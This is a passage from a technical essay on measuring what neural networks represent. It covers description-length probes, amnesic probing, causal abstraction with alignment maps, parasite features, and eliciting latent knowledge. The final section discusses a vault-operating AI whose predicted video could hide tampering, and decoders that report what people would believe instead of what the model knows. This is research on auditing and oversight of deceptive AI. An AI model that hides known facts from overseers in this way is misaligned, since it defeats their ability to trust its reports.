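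The invariance theorem's constant, *c*, contributes c/n bits per label, which shrinks at the same rate. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) similarly shows that for strings of *n* independent symbols, the expected complexity per symbol exceeds the entropy by at most c/n plus a term proportional to (log n)/n. But a decoder doesn't get longer as the number of labels grows, so *c* stays just as large relative to K(f).

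The parity example shows the effect. These are the costs in bits per label, with an interpreter of 10,000 bits for translating between languages:

| Labels | A: raw bits | B: noisy copy | C: raw bits plus the label | Possible effect of the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.473 | 0.005 | 10 |
| 1 million | 0.00002 | 0.469 | 0.000005 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 0.00000002 | 0.469 | 0.000000005 | 0.00001 |

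With a million labels, no such change of language could make B's code shorter than A's or C's. But the total lengths of A's and C's codes differ by 15 bits however many labels there are, and the interpreter always takes 10,000 bits.

The constant is only an upper limit, and most changes of language may have much smaller effects. But a small change to the language is enough to reverse a ranking. Given any general-purpose language, we can define a new one in which the program "1" runs one particular decoder, and a program that starts with 0 runs the rest of its text in the old language. The new language is still general-purpose, and no shortest program gets more than 1 bit longer, but choosing it is equivalent to choosing a prior that favors that decoder. Suppose the shortest decoders for two networks take 50 and 300 bits in the old language, and "1" runs the second. In the new language, the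 first takes at most 51 bits and the second takes 1 bit.

Grünwald warns in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that with small samples, the best hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of the syntax of the language used to describe it. More data normally solves this problem, but not in probing, because the decoder stays the same length.

We could keep the decoder's length in the measure by subtracting n · H(Y | R) from the total instead of dividing by *n*. Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length does this for the online code when the tolerance ε equals the remaining uncertainty. But the result still depends on the language or, for surplus description length, on the learner.

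Gács, Tromp and Vitányi prove a related theorem about a version of mutual information for individual strings, which uses program lengths in place of entropies. The average of this quantity lies between I − K(p) and I + 2K(p), apart from a constant, where I is ordinary mutual information and K(p) is the length of the shortest program that computes the joint distribution. They treat K(p) as an error term. But a program that computes the joint distribution of labels and activations can also compute each label's probability given the activations, as the ideal decoder does. The decoder is therefore no longer than the margin of error, so we can learn little from the theory about decoders this short.

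Program length is more useful when the quantities are large. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* considers explanations that are completely faithful, meaning a fixed program can use them to compute an AI system's output probabilities to any precision. Such an explanation, together with a codeword for the correct output, amounts to a program for that output. The length of the explanation plus the system's error in bits must therefore be at least the complexity of the output given the input, apart from a logarithmic term and a constant. If that complexity is a million bits, a 10,000-character explanation at 7 bits per character leaves an error of about 930,000 bits or more. A constant of 10,000 bits would change this bound by only about 1%.

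The theorem has almost no bearing on a single concept. A very short program can print "yes" or "no" whatever the input, so for a yes-or-no label the bound is smaller than the constant. The theorem also concerns explanations of everything a system does and sets no time limit.

### A short program that recovers the input

Agreeing on a language would not be enough, because some short decoders ignore what the network has computed. Mutual information can't distinguish an injective network's activations from its input, and the same is true of program length under certain assumptions. The argument below is our own, but it closely follows a theorem of Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, which says that applying a function to a string adds at most about as many bits of information as it takes to describe the function. We assume that:

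- the decoder can run the network, and the network's description doesn't count toward the decoder's length;
- different inputs produce different activations, recorded precisely enough to tell them apart;
- the number of possible inputs is finite, as it is for a language model with a limited context length;
- the decoder has no time limit.

Let D(input) and D(activations) be the lengths of the shortest decoders that reach some chosen level of misfit.

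1. A decoder that receives the input can run the network and then apply the best decoder for the activations. So D(input) ≤ D(activations) + a, where *a* is the length of the instruction to run the network up to the right layer.
2. A decoder that receives the activations can run the network on every possible input until one reproduces those activations, then apply the best decoder for the input. So D(activations) ≤ D(input) + b, where *b* is the length of the search program.
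3. The two lengths therefore differ by at most *a* or *b*, whichever is larger.

Neither *a* nor *b* depends on the concept or on how well the network is trained. The same reasoning applies at every level of misfit, so the structure functions for the input and the activations are nearly identical.

For example, suppose a network receives the raw bits of A and computes C. Without access to the network, the decoder for A takes 20 bits and the decoder for C takes 5. With access, a decoder for A can run the network and read the coordinate that equals the label, which takes 5 + a bits. The network's computation then no longer counts in favor of C.

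The assumption about precision is realistic. Among the 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues compared, the two closest final-layer vectors in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 0.000001. Running a search's result through the model can also show whether it is the right input. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) did this with prompts they had reconstructed from GPT-2's last layer. Correct reconstructions reproduced the original activations almost exactly. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated errors of incorrect reconstructions were about ten orders of magnitude larger than those of correct ones.

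Pimentel and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that learning to recover words from activations might take an unreasonably large dataset. A program that can run the network needs no dataset, because it can search for words that produce the same activations.

The assumption that the decoder need not include a description of the network is easier to dispute. Including one could add billions of bits for a large language model, and the argument would then establish very little. But it would still apply to untrained networks, which can be described briefly by the code that builds them and a random seed. For any concept, the decoder for an untrained network's activations would need to be only slightly longer than that description and the decoder for the input combined.

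### Fixing the language

Researchers could agree on a public programming language, as they agree on units of measurement. Nobody could then pick a language after seeing the results, and published lengths would be comparable. But the ranking of networks would still depend on the convention, because changing the language, unlike changing from meters to feet, may change the order of the lengths. Vereshchagin and Shen cite the unspecified constant that comes from the choice of language, along with the fact that no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity, to explain why algorithmic statistics is more theoretical than practical.

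Grünwald describes a more principled way to choose a code, which Rissanen proposed in early work on description length. We choose the code that minimizes the worst-case total length over all possible data. In the parity example, any of the 2²⁰ parities could be the right one, so the best code gives each 20 bits. This justifies A's code length, but only after we have decided that the decoders are parities. The method starts from a set of hypotheses, so we still have to choose V. Fixing the language also doesn't stop a decoder from searching for the input.

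### Limiting the decoder's time

A time limit can stop that search. Mistral-7B, an open language model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, too many for any computer to try.

But the limit may have to be much stricter if the decoder receives the activations at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm can then recover one token at a time, so it needs at most 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 trials. In tests on 10-token prompts, it recovered every token from the activations of a compressed Mistral-7B after trying an average of 0.19% of the vocabulary, or about 60 candidates, per token.

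An even stricter time limit is needed to block the first step of the argument, in which a decoder runs the network on the input. If there is time to run the network and then a decoder, but not to recover the input from the activations, the shortest decoder for the input is at most *a* bits longer than the shortest one for the activations, but the one for the activations may be much longer than the one for the input. A trained network could then seem to make a concept harder to read, but never much easier. The measure can show that a network makes a concept much easier to read only if the time limit is too short to compute the activations or the decoder has no access to the network.

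The result still depends on the time limit, as epiplexity does. It also depends on the programming language in a new way. An interpreter slows programs down, so a decoder may run within the limit in one language but exceed it in another.

The fastest known decoder may also be far from the fastest possible. Słowikowski and Majewski's most accurate settings recovered 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. On a shared set of 100 prompts, those settings took 30.6 seconds per token, compared with 0.65 seconds for Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, which made no errors. The main difference is that Nikolaou and colleagues test actual tokens throughout the search, while Słowikowski and Majewski choose a token only at the end. A researcher who knew only the slower method could wrongly conclude that a limit of 10 seconds per token prevents recovery.

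### Comparing the activations with the input and an untrained network

Another fix is to plot fit against complexity for the activations, the raw input and the activations of an untrained network. The gap between the activations and the input shows whether the network has made the concept easier to read, and the gap between the trained and untrained networks shows how much of that improvement comes from training.

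Comparing curves in the same language cancels any overhead that all the decoders share, such as the code for reading a vector, but not the language's effects on the length of particular decoders. In the earlier example, the new instruction lengthened one decoder by at most 1 bit and shortened the other by 299 bits.

Even so, the invariance theorem can make a large gap between two decoders' lengths meaningful. Suppose the interpreters between two languages take at most 10,000 bits in each direction. Changing the language then changes each decoder's length by at most 10,000 bits, so if the gap is more than 20,000 bits, the same decoder will be shorter in both languages. A researcher could report that this decoder is shorter in every language whose interpreters are within that limit, which is weaker than full objectivity but still useful.

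The 15-bit gap between A and C is far too small for this, but gaps in real experiments may be large enough. For part of speech, Voita and Titov's online code was 102 kilobits longer on a random ELMo layer than on the trained one. This does not prove that the shortest decoders differ by that much, because both code lengths are only upper bounds and include the extra bits that wrong predictions add.

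This repair also needs a time limit if the decoders can run the networks. Without one, the three curves nearly coincide, because each network's activations are as useful to the decoders as the input.

### Using the network's own next component

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the network component that receives the activations. The probe then measures how much information that component could extract. This quantity is V-information, where V is the set of functions that the component can compute with any weights. If the component is the network's final layer, which is usually linear, the principle recommends a linear probe.

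They applied it to attention heads, the components through which a transformer (the architecture of BERT and most language models) combines information from different words. An attention head multiplies the activations of words *i* and *j* by two matrices, P and Q, to get a score, and then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

αᵢⱼ = (P rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ)

wᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(αᵢₖ)

The probe has the same form and size as one of the model's heads, but its matrices start from random values. They are trained to predict the sentence's dependency tree, which records which word each word depends on. The probe computes a tree's probability by multiplying the weights of all the tree's links and dividing by the sum of such products over every possible tree. There are too many trees to list, but the matrix–tree theorem makes the sum easy to compute.

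These are the results for English, at the layer where each model scored highest:

| Model | Layer | Extractable by the probe (bits) | Share of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

With a deep neural network as the probe, the estimated total is 31.2 bits per sentence. An untrained model with BERT's architecture had far less extractable information. BERT also did well in Basque, Tamil and Turkish. A more restricted probe, with P and Q equal, extracted at most 23 bits in English, so a probe weaker than the model's own component would have underestimated the available information.

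Limiting V to decoders that a component of the network, such as an attention head, could compute means the definition doesn't depend on a choice of programming language, because it doesn't measure program length. It also rules out decoders that search for the input that produced a representation, because that search requires running the whole network, which one attention head can't do. The researcher can no longer choose V freely, since it depends on what the component can compute. When the question is what a network could use, this is a better reason for choosing a family of decoders than simplicity or accuracy.

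The result still depends on which component the researcher picks. In the parity example, a linear output layer can extract nothing from A. A block with one hidden layer of 20 standard nonlinear units could compute the parity of any subset, so it would extract the full 1 bit. In general, all the later layers together could extract more than a single block. Comparisons between networks with different architectures are also ambiguous, since a higher score may reflect a more capable component instead of more readable activations.

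The researcher must also decide how to interpret the component's output. An attention head computes weights, and Pimentel and colleagues chose to read those weights as a tree. Their probe also learns its matrices from labeled trees, and V-information doesn't count the bits needed to find the right matrices. The network could have contained this decoder, but doesn't necessarily contain it.

They tested this by replacing the trained probe's weights with those from BERT's own attention heads. No single head's weights closely matched the syntax trees, although several heads might each handle part of the structure. The 28.0 bits are therefore an estimate of the most that one head could extract, and how much syntax BERT uses is still unknown.

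## Encoding a concept and using it

A short code shows that a concept is easy to extract from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Suppose two networks both compute representation C, which consists of the 20 raw bits plus a last coordinate that always equals the label. The first network's output layer copies the last coordinate. The second's copies the first raw bit and gives the last coordinate a weight of zero. V-information, code length and the structure function are the same for both networks because their activations and labels are identical, but only the first network uses the parity. Changing the last coordinate and checking whether the output changes would distinguish them.

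### Removing a concept

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, compared networks trained on tasks that required a grammatical property with networks trained on tasks that did not. The properties were verb tense, subject number and object number (singular or plural). Probes recovered each property about equally well from both kinds of network. They did so even when the networks learned their word vectors from scratch, so pretrained vectors can't have supplied the property.

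Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly, by deleting a property from BERT's activations:

1. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations that BERT uses to predict words.
2. They removed the directions that the classifier relied on, by projecting the activations onto the remaining ones.
3. They repeated both steps until a new classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common value.
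4. They passed the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measured its accuracy.

As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly (it could see the word it was predicting). These are the results:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (%) | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
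|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe can find phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, but deleting the information about them does not harm BERT's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, they found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, though six cases are too few to rule one out.

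The result for dependency labels is weaker than it looks, since removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When the word was hidden from BERT, both kinds of removal reduced accuracy to 4.67%, so by the study's own standard there was no evidence that BERT used the labels. The result for the 45 part-of-speech tags is more convincing, because accuracy recovered to 92.7% when the researchers supplied the correct tags and retrained the output layer. The method deletes only information that a linear classifier can extract, so BERT may still use a property stored in another form.

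### Three criteria for representation

Harding proposed three criteria for representation in a 2023 paper on language processing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) explains that the criteria concern what information activations carry about a feature, what causal role the activations play in a particular task, and whether they can misrepresent the feature.

A code length tests the first criterion, and is a stricter test than mutual information because the information must also be easy to extract. It can't test the second, as the two networks with representation C show, and it bears on the third only indirectly. Representation B, the noisy copy, is wrong in 10% of cases, which adds about 470 bits to its code whether or not the network uses B's bit. If the network's output follows the bit even when it is wrong, we could say that the network misrepresents the parity. If the output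 ignores the bit, B is just a noisy signal with no effect.

*Representation in large language models* rejects the third criterion and objects that tying representation to one task makes the account less general. Neither objection affects the need to test whether the network uses the concept.

### Swapping part of a computation

Deleting a concept shows whether its absence affects the network's behavior, but not how the network uses it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test, in which researchers propose an algorithm and check whether the network responds to changes as the algorithm would. The basic experiment is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the computation on one input into the computation on another.

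Consider a task with two pairs of items. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares each pair separately and then compares the two results. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher would:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose that only the first pair matches in the base, so the answer is "no", and that the first pair doesn't match in the source.
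2. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace its result for the first pair with the source's. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the algorithm's answer becomes "yes".
3. Run the network on both inputs up to some layer, and apply an alignment map to both activation vectors. This is an invertible function meant to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinates.
4. Copy the coordinates for the first pair from the source to the base, undo the map, and run the rest of the network.
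5. Check whether the network also answers "yes".

The intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Researchers usually train the alignment map to maximize this agreement, then measure the accuracy on new pairs of inputs. If the accuracy is high, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

For the two networks with representation C, no map is needed. Swapping the last coordinate changes the first network's output but not the second's. However, a sufficiently powerful map would make the second network appear to use the parity too.

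### With unrestricted maps, any algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if alignment maps can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test on every network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
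- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nothing is swapped.

The proof constructs a very irregular map. Because there are more real numbers than inputs, each coordinate of the map's output can identify the entire input. A vector that mixes coordinates from two inputs therefore identifies both, which determines the algorithm's answer after the swap. If no ordinary input produces this mixed vector, the map can pair it with any unused activation vector that makes the network give that answer. The map itself has then computed the algorithm's answer. The decoder in the previous section had the same flaw, since it recovered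 the input and computed the concept itself.

The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested learned maps. They trained networks with three layers of 16 units on the task with two pairs. With linear maps, intervention accuracy for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in all three layers, so the apparent difference between layers depended on the map. Nonlinear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained, randomly initialized networks. As the networks trained, simpler maps became more accurate.

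Not every algorithm could be aligned in practice. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies the first item and does the rest in a single step. A nonlinear map could exceed 99% accuracy on 1,000 training swaps but could not exceed 55% on 1.28 million, probably because the map was too small to represent the function in the proof.

In another experiment, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a network to evaluate a logical formula by one of two equivalent algorithms. In the layer where they had built in the algorithm's variables, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a nearly perfect score and the other about 75%. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared. This is stronger evidence than the results on untrained networks, because the test failed to identify an algorithm that the researchers had built in.

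They found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence with the recipient's name, for example when Juana and Kristi find something and Kristi gives it to Juana. The proposed algorithm picks a name based on the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialized models of every size. Nonlinear maps also aligned it, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, although those models never learned the task.

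The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a map with eight layers had nearly perfect intervention accuracy from the start of training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The complexity of the map needed therefore provides information about training that intervention accuracy alone does not.

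Linear maps may miss concepts that a network stores nonlinearly, while with unrestricted maps almost any concept counts as represented. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. V-information similarly depends on which decoders are allowed.

### Testing on new names

The proof's map is an extreme case of overfitting, so one remedy is to test maps on inputs unlike those used in training. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialized 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, nonlinear maps were still perfectly accurate and linear maps fairly accurate.

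This suggests that the maps for the untrained model had memorized facts about particular names, much as a probe memorizes words in Hewitt and Liang's control task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues conclude that any such analysis should test generalization. This requirement is useful, but the researcher has to decide what counts as new data, and some false alignments generalize well.

### Parasite features

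*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can make a network appear to use a concept that it doesn't. For example, we could take a language model that correctly writes "the key is" and "the keys are", and add a neuron that is −1 when the subject is a man and +1 when it is a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. An interchange intervention can still make the model appear to follow an absurd rule in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are", even though it doesn't follow that rule.

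Let *g* be the value of the new neuron, and let *n* be the activation along a direction that controls the verb, so that the model writes "is" when *n* is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so *n* is −1 for both. We can choose a linear alignment map for which swapping one coordinate has this effect on the base's activations:

(g, n) → (g, n) + (g_source − g_base) · (1, 1.5)

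If the base is "the man" and the source is "the woman", the difference in *g* is 2. The swap therefore raises *n* by 3, from −1 to 2, and the model outputs "are". If both subjects are men, nothing changes. The map has moved information from a neuron that the model never uses to a direction that it does use.

A parasite feature combines two directions in activation space. The discriminative direction separates inputs by some property, here gender. The steering direction changes the output when someone pushes the activations along it. The feature is parasitic if the two directions are causally independent in the model's normal operation and the alignment map uses the discriminative direction to move activations along the steering direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't define causal independence exactly, but they give conditions that should usually be enough for it, such as the two properties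 being unrelated in the training data. Parasite features can arise in real models without an added neuron, since these models often have directions that separate inputs by properties irrelevant to the task.

Restricting maps to linear ones does not exclude parasites, because linking two directions is a linear operation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever both directions exist, are not parallel, and separate the activations clearly enough. They prove a similar theorem for rotations, with stricter conditions. Rotations are more restrictive because they can't amplify a difference. In our example, a rotation could raise *n* by at most 1, which only brings it to the boundary between "is" and "are". If the neuron's values were −3 and +3, a rotation could raise *n* by 3 and change the verb.

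The experiments allowed a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates. The first experiment tested the gender rule on Pythia-1b. Because a sentence can continue grammatically in several ways, the effect was measured by how much a swap shifted the odds between singular and plural verbs, rather than by accuracy. The slightly more flexible maps had strong effects across layers, stronger than those of rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, at the best layer for each kind of map, they shifted the odds by a factor of about 17, compared with 8 for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds reached about 12. Swapping a genuine feature, the subject's number, shifted the odds by a factor of about 74 in Pythia-1b.

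The second, more realistic task was two-digit addition, which Llama-3.1-8B performs with 99.1% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model computes whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry value in 27 + 64 with that from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not align this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps aligned it with high accuracy.

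Two further tests suggest that this alignment is parasitic. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues deleted the two directions that the map had found, the model got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% when they deleted two random directions. Models can compensate for deleted parts, so this result alone is not conclusive. They then trained maps to make the same carry information change the answer by another amount, from 1 to 9, instead of 10. Every version worked at least 96.6% of the time. No sensible method of addition would change an answer by 7 because of a carry, so the original map's success with 10 is not good evidence that the model uses a carry variable.

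Parasites can also pass a test on new words. In another experiment, a map made a review's topic, entertainment or food, control whether Llama-3.1-8B judged the review positive or negative. Swapping the topic shifted the odds by a factor of 37 on average, even though the test used nouns and adjectives that were absent from training.

### Charging for the alignment map

Description length could limit alignment maps as it limits probes. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the algorithm's answers to a list of swaps, and both have the network and the inputs. She could describe a map φ and then use the network's predictions to encode the answers:

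L = L(φ) + Σ −log₂ p(algorithm's answer | swap made with φ)

This proposal is our extension of Voita and Titov's codes. It would exclude a map that stores a separate answer for every swap. Storing yes-or-no answers takes about 1 bit each, which is no better than sending them without the network. The proposal should also penalize the complex maps that untrained Pythia models needed, although the number of layers in a map is only a rough guide to its code length. Memorized names might still allow some compression, because each name occurs in many swaps. Researchers would therefore need to compare the result with that of a randomly initialized network, as they do for probes.

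Penalizing maps by program length alone would not work. A short program with access to the network and the algorithm could, in principle, recover both inputs from the mixed vector, run the algorithm, and search for activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The map in the proof is essentially such a program. Excluding it would require a time limit or a restricted family of maps, as with decoders.

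Parasite features would survive even then, because they take few bits to describe. The proof in *Parasite Features* builds its map from two directions and one number for the strength of the link. In a layer of Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096 activations, that is 8,193 numbers, or about 57,000 bits at 7 bits each. A genuine feature that needs only one direction would take about 29,000 bits. But there are 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, which give about 66 million pairs of base and source. Spread over that many swaps, the parasite's extra bits come to less than a thousandth of a bit per swap. If the model has no genuine linear feature for the carry, the parasite may be the available map with the shortest description.

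Penalizing complexity more heavily would not solve this, because it would also exclude genuine features that take several directions to describe. It also could not distinguish a plausible parasite from an absurd one, because the map that changes a sum by 10 and the map that changes it by 7 have the same form and should take about the same number of bits to describe.

A control algorithm would be more informative. Researchers could use maps of the same kind to align the network with a rule it almost certainly doesn't follow, such as one in which a carry changes the answer by 7 instead of 10, and compare the code lengths. If both rules take the same number of bits to align, the short code for the proposed algorithm is not evidence that the network uses the carry variable. A longer code for the control would support the proposed algorithm, but researchers would still have to check that the aligned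 directions affect the network's output when no activations are swapped.

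## Latent knowledge: when the simplest decoder is the wrong one

Every method so far relies on labels from people or a rule. But an auditor may care most about facts that nobody can check, such as whether a model has detected a danger that its output doesn't mention. A decoder would then have to learn from cases people can label and still give the right answers in cases they can't. A short code for the labels does not guarantee this, because the labels record what people believe.

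### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond to illustrate the problem. An AI system operates the vault's machinery. One of its networks, the predictor, takes a video from the vault's camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

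Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake, or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the video in such a case, the predictor presumably has to infer that the tampering will happen, so its activations would contain that fact even though the predicted video doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues call the task of getting a network to report such facts "eliciting latent knowledge".

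The obvious approach is to train a decoder to answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the activations, using cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two decoders would fit those labels:

- **The direct reporter** (their "direct translator") finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and translates it into an answer.
- **The human simulator** extracts the predicted video from the activations and works out what a person who watched it would believe.

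If a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct reporter answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes". In the training cases the two always agree, because people can tell what happened. Testing on new labeled cases doesn't distinguish them, since people can label only the cases they understand.

Better labels rule out some wrong decoders but not all of them. Someone who operates the vault and tries to fool other people can correctly label cases that an observer would get wrong. Those labels rule out a decoder that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer who knows every trick a person could devise. If AI assistants teach people more, a decoder can simulate the better-informed people too. That decoder would still fail when the predictor relies on something that even they don't understand.

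### Equal fit, different code lengths

The direct reporter and the decoder that simulates a person fit the labels equally well, so V-information can't separate them if V contains both. The decoder with the shorter description gives the shorter two-part code, so description length selects the direct reporter only if direct reporting is simpler than simulating a person.

A variant of the parity example shows that either decoder can be shorter. Suppose people labeled 1,000 cases by whether the diamond was in the vault, and the camera was accurate in all of them. In one network, the diamond's presence is the parity of a hidden subset of 20 bits, and another coordinate records whether the camera shows a diamond. The direct reporter takes about 20 bits to describe and the human simulator about 5. In a second network, one coordinate records whether the diamond is there, but the camera image is spread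 over 20 other bits, and the rule a person uses to interpret it takes 20 bits to describe. The direct reporter now takes about 5 bits and the human simulator about 20.

Now suppose the camera misled people in two of the second network's 1,000 cases, so two labels are wrong. The human simulator reproduces both mistakes, so they require no extra bits. The direct reporter's answers differ from those two labels, so encoding all 1,000 labels takes about 21 bits, even if it gives each of its answers the ideal probability of 99.8%.

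| Network | Wrong labels | Direct reporter (bits) | Human simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth must be computed, human belief is stored | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Truth is stored, human belief must be computed | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Truth is stored, human belief must be computed | 2 | 26 | 20 |

More data makes this worse. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, the mistakes would add about 208 bits to the direct reporter's code, while the human simulator's code would stay at 20 bits.

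Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the damage from labeling errors. Training could penalize an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, AI critics could point out how a label might be wrong, and researchers could recheck the few labels that most influence the decoder. They consider these errors a secondary problem, because even perfect labels would not settle the choice between the two decoders.

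### Penalties and their counterexamples

Most of the report looks for a penalty that would make training produce the direct reporter. It proposes a penalty, then looks for any plausible situation in which that penalty fails. In these situations, the predictor and the person both make inferences using linked variables, but their variables differ.

**Penalizing complexity** is the description-length principle. It seems promising because the human simulator must contain a whole model of how people understand the world, whereas the direct reporter only needs to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But the direct reporter gets longer as the predictor's variables become more remote from human concepts, while the length of the human simulator depends only on the human model. For example, the direct reporter could be long if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields and the question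 is how many people are in a room.

Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by three simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they think in terms of objects with typical behaviors, such as one that moves diagonally. The direct reporter must store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator stores how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues assume that this description grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the human simulator is shorter. This also assumes that the patterns have no short description.

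Penalizing computation time might help because the human simulator has to infer everything from the video, while the direct reporter can look up what the predictor has already inferred. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up an answer may mean combining a great many of them. The computation needed to simulate a person doesn't grow with the predictor, provided that the training cases don't require difficult inferences. Adding hard cases helps only if the direct reporter can solve them with less computation than the human simulator. An encrypted message, for instance, might be too hard for both decoders. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the others, and leave open whether a clever choice of training cases could give the direct reporter a lasting advantage.

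**Penalizing dependence on late variables** uses the order of the predictor's computation, in which the predicted video comes last. The direct reporter can answer once the predictor has computed that a theft occurs, but the human simulator needs the whole video, because a fake screen might rip later and reveal the theft. The penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce the activations a decoder reads, plus the decoder's own computation.

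In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether it is. A decoder can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. The penalty favors this shortcut if it ever saves time in training.

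Another proposal is to check the decoder's answers across many cases. Suppose some unusual action gives a robber a 49% chance of tampering with the camera, while the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber. People don't know what the action does and think that tampering and a successful defense are equally likely. The diamond looks safe about half the time, so the human simulator reports tampering in 25% of cases and a safe diamond in 25%, but both in only 0.5%. The two are independent in the predictor's model, so at those rates they should occur together in about 6% of cases. That discrepancy could expose the simulator. However, a more elaborate decoder could adjust its answers to pass the check, perhaps while remaining simpler than one that reports directly.

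These counterexamples show that none of the penalties guarantees a direct reporter, but they don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator. Which decoder is simpler depends on how a real network stores the information it has computed.

### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels cause the problem, one response is to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations that behaves as truth should:

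1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record the model's activations for both.
2. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, by minimizing the average of

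   [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

4. Answer each question with the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. On its own, this term would let the probe output 0.5 every time, so the second term penalizes the probe when neither probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

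On average over five models and 10 datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for any bias toward one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In another test, starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained accurate (82.1% before and 83.8% after). Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unusual prompt may have confused it rather than led it to imitate mistakes, which weakens the test as evidence of hidden knowledge.

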